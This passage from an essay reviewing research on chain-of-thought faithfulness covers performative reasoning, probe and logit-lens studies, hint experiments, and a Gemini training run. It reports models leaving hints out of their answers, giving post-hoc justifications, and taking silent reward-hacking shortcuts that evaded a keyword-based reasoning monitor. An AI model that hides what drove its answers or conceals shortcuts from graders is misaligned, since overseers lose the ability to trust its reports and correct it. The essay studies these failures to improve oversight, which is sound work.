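Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, give a more discouraging example of copied reasoning. They trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 mazes to imitate the search steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. The network solved 80% of new mazes of the same kind. But it solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. The length of its reasoning loosely matched the work A* would have needed, but only in mazes like those it had trained on.

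Palod and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is not evidence of a hard problem or of much thinking. Their network learned to write text that looked like a search without being able to search in general. But nothing suggests that it had settled on an answer before writing the text, so this isn't performative reasoning in the sense used here. An empty grid was also unfamiliar to the network, and may have been hard for it even though A* solves it easily.

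Length may be more informative for general-purpose reasoning models. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's responses were more than twice as long when the model tried at least one other answer first as when it went straight to its final one.

### Counting steps that change nothing

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine models on seven sets of problems. The researchers used a logit lens, which converts activations partway through a network into probabilities for the next word. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% and whether it had appeared in the text yet. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps.

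The researchers classed 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the model kept writing while the answer's probability barely changed. They interpret these mostly as text the model wrote after settling on an answer.

This figure is a share of the mismatches, not of all steps, so it is not a rate of performative reasoning. The definition also requires only that the probability stay about the same, so a step can count as confabulated when the correct answer has already appeared in the text but the model still gives it a low probability. This could happen when the model is just listing the options. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the model had not settled on the answer at least two steps before writing it.

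Li and colleagues found stronger evidence in another test, where they replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from a different problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, compared with 2.1 points when they did the same to a random step. The models seem to have made little use of the confabulated steps.

They also compared stopping a model at a confabulated step with stopping it at a nearby one. Stopping at the confabulated step gave better results on several tests with simple answers, but made no difference on competition mathematics or GPQA-Diamond. This broadly fits the finding that performative reasoning is more common on easier questions.

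Li and colleagues also report that reasoning tended to help most on the problems where the two checks agreed least. That would be a problem for oversight, but the pattern disappears without one set of planning problems, ProsQA. The models almost never solved these without reasoning, yet the logit lens often gave the right answer a high probability early in the text. A model that needed the reasoning to find the answer probably had not settled on it that early, so the logit lens may have been detecting a candidate answer instead.

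The study adds some evidence about imitation by comparing Qwen models with versions distilled from R1. In the distilled versions, agreement between the two checks was almost the same at 7 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion. Most of the drop at 32 billion came from one set of questions. So learning to reason like R1 did not consistently make the text a better or worse guide to when the model had its answer.

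### A guess that the model is still checking

An answer that a probe reads early may be only a first guess. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in her head and gets 864 may recheck the steps before she says it. A mind reader could report "864" before she started checking, but that wouldn't make the check a performance.

One of R1's responses shows how this can happen. The question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% while R1 was reasoning as if the code were in Python 2. Then R1's text brought up the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to another answer. Someone looking only at the probe before that point might have concluded that R1 had finished reasoning.

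Scalena and colleagues also found that models often held a different answer with fairly high confidence before the commitment boundary and then dropped it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a model itself favoured usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of its reasoning, and warns against treating early probe confidence as commitment.

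A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested activations just before a model named one of the wrong options. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to identify the final answer at the same points was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was about 19%.

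This is a serious problem for some probe studies, but probably not for the R1 result. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning turned on, a setup much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. They could not determine why the two settings gave opposite results. R1's forced answers also roughly agreed with its probe results.

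Li and colleagues reply to the objection about checking by analyzing 1,704 confabulated steps, in which the model's answer never changed. They argue that real checking would sometimes have changed it. But they had defined these steps as ones in which the answer's probability barely moved, which nearly guarantees the result. If a check had found a mistake, the probability would have moved and the step would not have counted.

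The early-stopping results are a better reply. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence lowered its accuracy on MMLU by only about 3%, so if R1 was checking its answers, the checks rarely helped. But a check can be real even if it rarely finds anything, as when a pilot goes through a checklist. One way to test whether a model is really checking would be to plant a mistake in its earlier work and see whether it notices. If it keeps confirming the wrong answer, it is probably only performing, because real checking should sometimes catch the mistake.

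### Choosing an action before reasoning about it

Most of these studies used exam questions, but *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked at a choice that agents often face, whether to use a tool such as a search engine. A simple probe could predict the choice with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning.

The researchers then altered the activations to push the model toward the opposite choice, which changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The early signal therefore affects the choice as well as predicting it, though only slightly at the low end of that range. When the choice changed, the model often wrote reasons for the new one instead of resisting it.

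This is close to post-hoc justification, even though the reasons come before the action in the text. A developer reading one of these responses would see a reason followed by a matching choice, as in a cleaned-up recording where a player seems to explain a turn before making it.

### Whether an audience has anything to do with it

Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning to training that mainly rewards right answers. Relevant, mostly true reasoning helps models reach those answers, so they learn to write it. But the reward does little to encourage them to be brief or to state an answer as soon as they have one. On this account, a model may keep writing because training doesn't penalize extra words, rather than to hold an audience as a streamer does.

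None of these studies traces performative reasoning to training data that people produced for an audience. The researchers compared models, questions and training methods, but not kinds of speech in the training data. The large models had learned from a lot of text that people wrote for readers, so the studies can't rule out that such text contributed.

If researchers trained matched copies of a model on think-aloud reports and on narration, they could also measure the gap between probe and monitor in each. They would need to compare the copies on questions that were about equally hard for both without reasoning. Otherwise, one copy might seem more performative just because it could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

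## What models leave out when they write for a reader

A reasoning model usually works through a problem in its reasoning and then writes an answer addressed to the user. If models pick up the habits of people talking to an audience, those habits should be strongest in the answer. Researchers can therefore look for what a model writes in its reasoning but leaves out of its answer.

### Planting a misleading hint

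Researchers need to know about something that influenced the model to catch it leaving that out. In the hint experiment, a version of the hidden-cue test, they add a misleading clue to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B when it is really C. If the model then chooses B, they check whether it mentions the professor.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models hints such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the answers. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the hints, just as no shopper in the stocking study mentioned position. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

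Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced them.

### The reasoning and the answer side by side

A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines the reasoning and the answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that a hint pointed to. Software searched each for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

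| Where the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

One question was about the percentage of Americans who consider it very important to have media free of government censorship. According to the hint, unauthorized access to the answer key had shown the answer to be B. GPT-OSS 120B repeated this in its reasoning, concluded that it should choose B, and gave the user only the letter. DeepSeek-R1 also chose B, but wrote in its answer that it was relying on the hint about unauthorized access.

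The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 93.0%, and none of that model's 819 answers contained a keyword. A model that mentions the hint in neither text also gets a low share, so a low share doesn't always indicate openness. A model can also be open in its reasoning but not in its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best score in *Lie to Me*, 89.9%, but in 92.5% of its cases only the reasoning mentioned the hint.

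The kind of hint mattered too. Sycophancy hints rely on a model's tendency to agree with people, in this case a professor. Models mentioned the professor in both texts 58.8% of the time and only in the reasoning 38.7% of the time. With unethical hints, which offer improperly obtained information, models mentioned the hint only in the reasoning 62.7% of the time. The difference seems to be about appearances, since using a stolen answer key sounds less respectable than deferring to a professor.

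But the contrast doesn't hold for every model. GPT-OSS 120B, Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale left both kinds of hint out of their answers over 90% of the time. They also account for a larger share of the unethical cases than of the sycophancy cases, which exaggerates the overall contrast. Without these three models, the figures would be about 30% for sycophancy and 50% for unethical hints, so most of the difference would remain.

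### Whether a short answer hides anything

Keyword matching is a crude way to detect an admission. The keywords include "source" for metadata hints and "consistent" for consistency hints, and both words are common in reasoning about science. The reasoning typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so it had far more chances to match by accident than a short answer did. Reasoning that merely restates the question will also match.

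The search can also miss admissions. Step-3.5-Flash once wrote that D was correct "as indicated by the provided answer key". This counts as an omission because it contains none of the words "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" or "confidential". The sentence leaves out how someone got the key, but a reader can still see that the model relied on one.

The keywords also don't show whether a model credited the hint with changing its answer. Sycophancy hints were among the least acknowledged in *Lie to Me*, where language models judged the responses, but they were the most openly mentioned in the keyword study. Young suggests that the change of method may explain the reversal. This seems likely, since a model can write "the professor" without admitting that it followed the professor.

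The biggest difficulty is that many of the answers were only one letter long. Young read more than 60 cases and found that single letters made up most of the omissions by the models with the highest omission rates. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was right, noted that the answer key gave C, and chose C. Its entire answer was "C". That answer doesn't mention the answer key, but it doesn't mention the anatomy either, and a habit of giving short answers would produce the same text.

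Researchers could test whether a model leaves something out for brevity or to conceal it by asking for three sentences of reasons with every answer. If the model then mentioned the anatomy but not the answer key, brevity would no longer explain the omission. The researchers would also need to set the length limit high enough for a full response. In Young's study, about 6.5% of all responses and 27% of those from Step-3.5-Flash hit a length limit, which may have cut off an admission.

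Brevity can't explain every case. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged evidence for option B in its reasoning. But it answered D, the hinted option, and gave the reader a post-hoc justification about diluted urine that had appeared nowhere in the reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B once wrote in its reasoning that it would not state that "D is false", to avoid confusing the user. Young gives no counts for these patterns, so it isn't clear how common they are.

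Models that admit to following a hint still follow it. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 328 of 498 questions with the professor hint. But users can discount an answer if they read that the model deferred to a professor, and may well believe it if they read about diluted urine instead.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

A model may also leave out a hint by chance. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any explanation has to compress the computation behind it, so an explanation that omits a hint may only be incomplete. They sampled 128 responses per question from each of three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses that followed the hint mentioned it.

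When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra responses hardly helped when the hint was a metadata tag or a visual marker.

The 90% figure could come from a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses, since the chance of at least one mention in 16 would then be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A monitor normally reads one response, so at that rate it would miss the hint most of the time.

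Zaman and Srivastava also took reasoning that never mentioned the hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had affected them. But this is an editing test, and the agent that writes "left is shorter" at the fork would also pass it, even though the reason it gives is false.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants a reason inside the model's own reasoning, then checks whether the model reports its influence. For example, one inserted thought says that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The planted thoughts affected the outputs, but the models didn't report this. The tester knows that the thought was in the text the model was working from, so a failure to mention it can't be explained by the model reasoning without words.

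### Telling models that someone is watching

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether models, like people, explain themselves differently when they know they have an audience. Eleven models answered MMLU questions containing hints toward wrong options. In one condition, the instructions also said that the model's reasoning was being "monitored and logged for research purposes" and should be accurate. The models mentioned the hint in 21.8% of trials with this note and 20.7% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

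Stronger wording had slightly more effect. In a smaller experiment that combined several messages, including a warning that hidden influences would be flagged, the models mentioned 39.5% of hints, compared with 33.2% for the basic note.

The note may have added little because the models were already writing for a reader. Mehta's instructions told them to think step by step before giving a final answer, and software searched their responses for signs of the hint. Ordinary chat models write this "reasoning" as part of their reply to a user, so it is closer to the answers in Young's study than to the reasoning there.

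After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In the condition without the note, the models said they had noticed the hint 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and deliberately left them out.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The question was still in the conversation, so a model could look back and find the hint whether or not it had influenced the earlier answer. The follow-up also encourages the model to say yes, as Mehta acknowledges. In another experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported finding them about 68.2% of the time. One model described the option "Blue Whale" as a hint because it was so obviously the largest mammal.

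In most trials, the models also had no influence from the hint to report, since they chose the hinted option in only 1,281 of 5,788 trials. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" despite a tag marking the wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified, but not mentioning the tag counted against it. A model that ignores a hint isn't hiding anything by leaving it out of its reasoning.

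The outcome counts allow a better estimate. Models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 trials. None of these were in the condition that explicitly told models to report hints, where they always did. The other conditions had 3,819 trials, so the rate there was 10%. These counts also need some caution, because Mehta lists 317 of the 382 as cases where the model denied the hint when asked. If models confirmed the hint about 99% of the time, there should have been only about 33 denials in total.

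Some individual omissions are still troubling. GPT-5.2 read that a user who was usually correct believed Jupiter was known as the Red Planet. When asked which planet has that name, it chose Jupiter, citing the Great Red Spot without mentioning the user. That is almost certainly not why it chose Jupiter, but a model could give such a reason without intending to deceive.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

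Google has described a case in which models learned to leave something out because a grader was reading. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

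Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% measures a fall in vocabulary, not in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have indicated that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

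In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it is only one comparison.

The effect might also vary between developers. Cheng (2026) observes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models tend to do better than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control their chain of thought. Models with more control may learn to leave things out more easily, but Google's run doesn't test this.

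A penalty like this can backfire. In an invented example, a model gets 1 point for code that passes its tests and loses 0.8 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

| What the model does | Average points for passing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
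| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut earn 1 point, so training doesn't favour the silent one. The penalty makes open cheating earn less than honest work, which is presumably what a developer would want, but it leaves silent cheating with the highest reward. A grader that could spot the shortcut in the code would avoid this problem, because the model couldn't escape the penalty by changing its words.

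### Graders and human narrators

An agent trained to imitate human narrators can also leave out the real cause of an action, but it does so by copying the narrators' omissions. If players follow the light and say "left is shorter", an agent trained on them won't mention the light either. It gains nothing by hiding the light, and because its target is a fixed recording, training stops pushing it toward further omissions once its words match.

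A model trained with a grader learns to leave out what the grader penalizes in its writing, whereas an imitator leaves out what its human examples left out. Google's model at first mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, and the penalty discouraged it from doing so. If it had found a kind of shortcut that no human had described, the same penalty could have taught it not to mention that either.

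The remedies differ as well. Developers can hide the reasoning from the grader, as in Google's comparable run, but this doesn't help an agent whose examples never mentioned the light. That agent needs better examples, or other training that rewards it for reporting the light.

Developers often combine the two kinds of training. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a method that first trains a model on examples and then uses reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. The method is meant to put as little pressure as possible on the reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to trick whoever grades it. But the speaker concedes that the first stage does apply some pressure, since the model learns from examples of reasoning.

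Models can leave things out of their reasoning even when nobody grades it. Young cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in their tasks mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result from training with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing text too different from what it would have written before. The model learned to cheat, but its reasoning still read as a real attempt to solve the problem.

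A KL penalty works a little like training a model to imitate its earlier self. Rewriting a long chain of thought to describe a new way of cheating would presumably be a large departure from the model's old text, while changing a few lines of code would be a small one. The model may therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty if it changes the action and keeps the old explanation.

Grading can also affect a model through the people it imitates. If MIRI's writers had learned to leave out a reason because reviewers disliked it, a model trained on their stories would have learned to leave it out too, even if no one had graded the model's own output.
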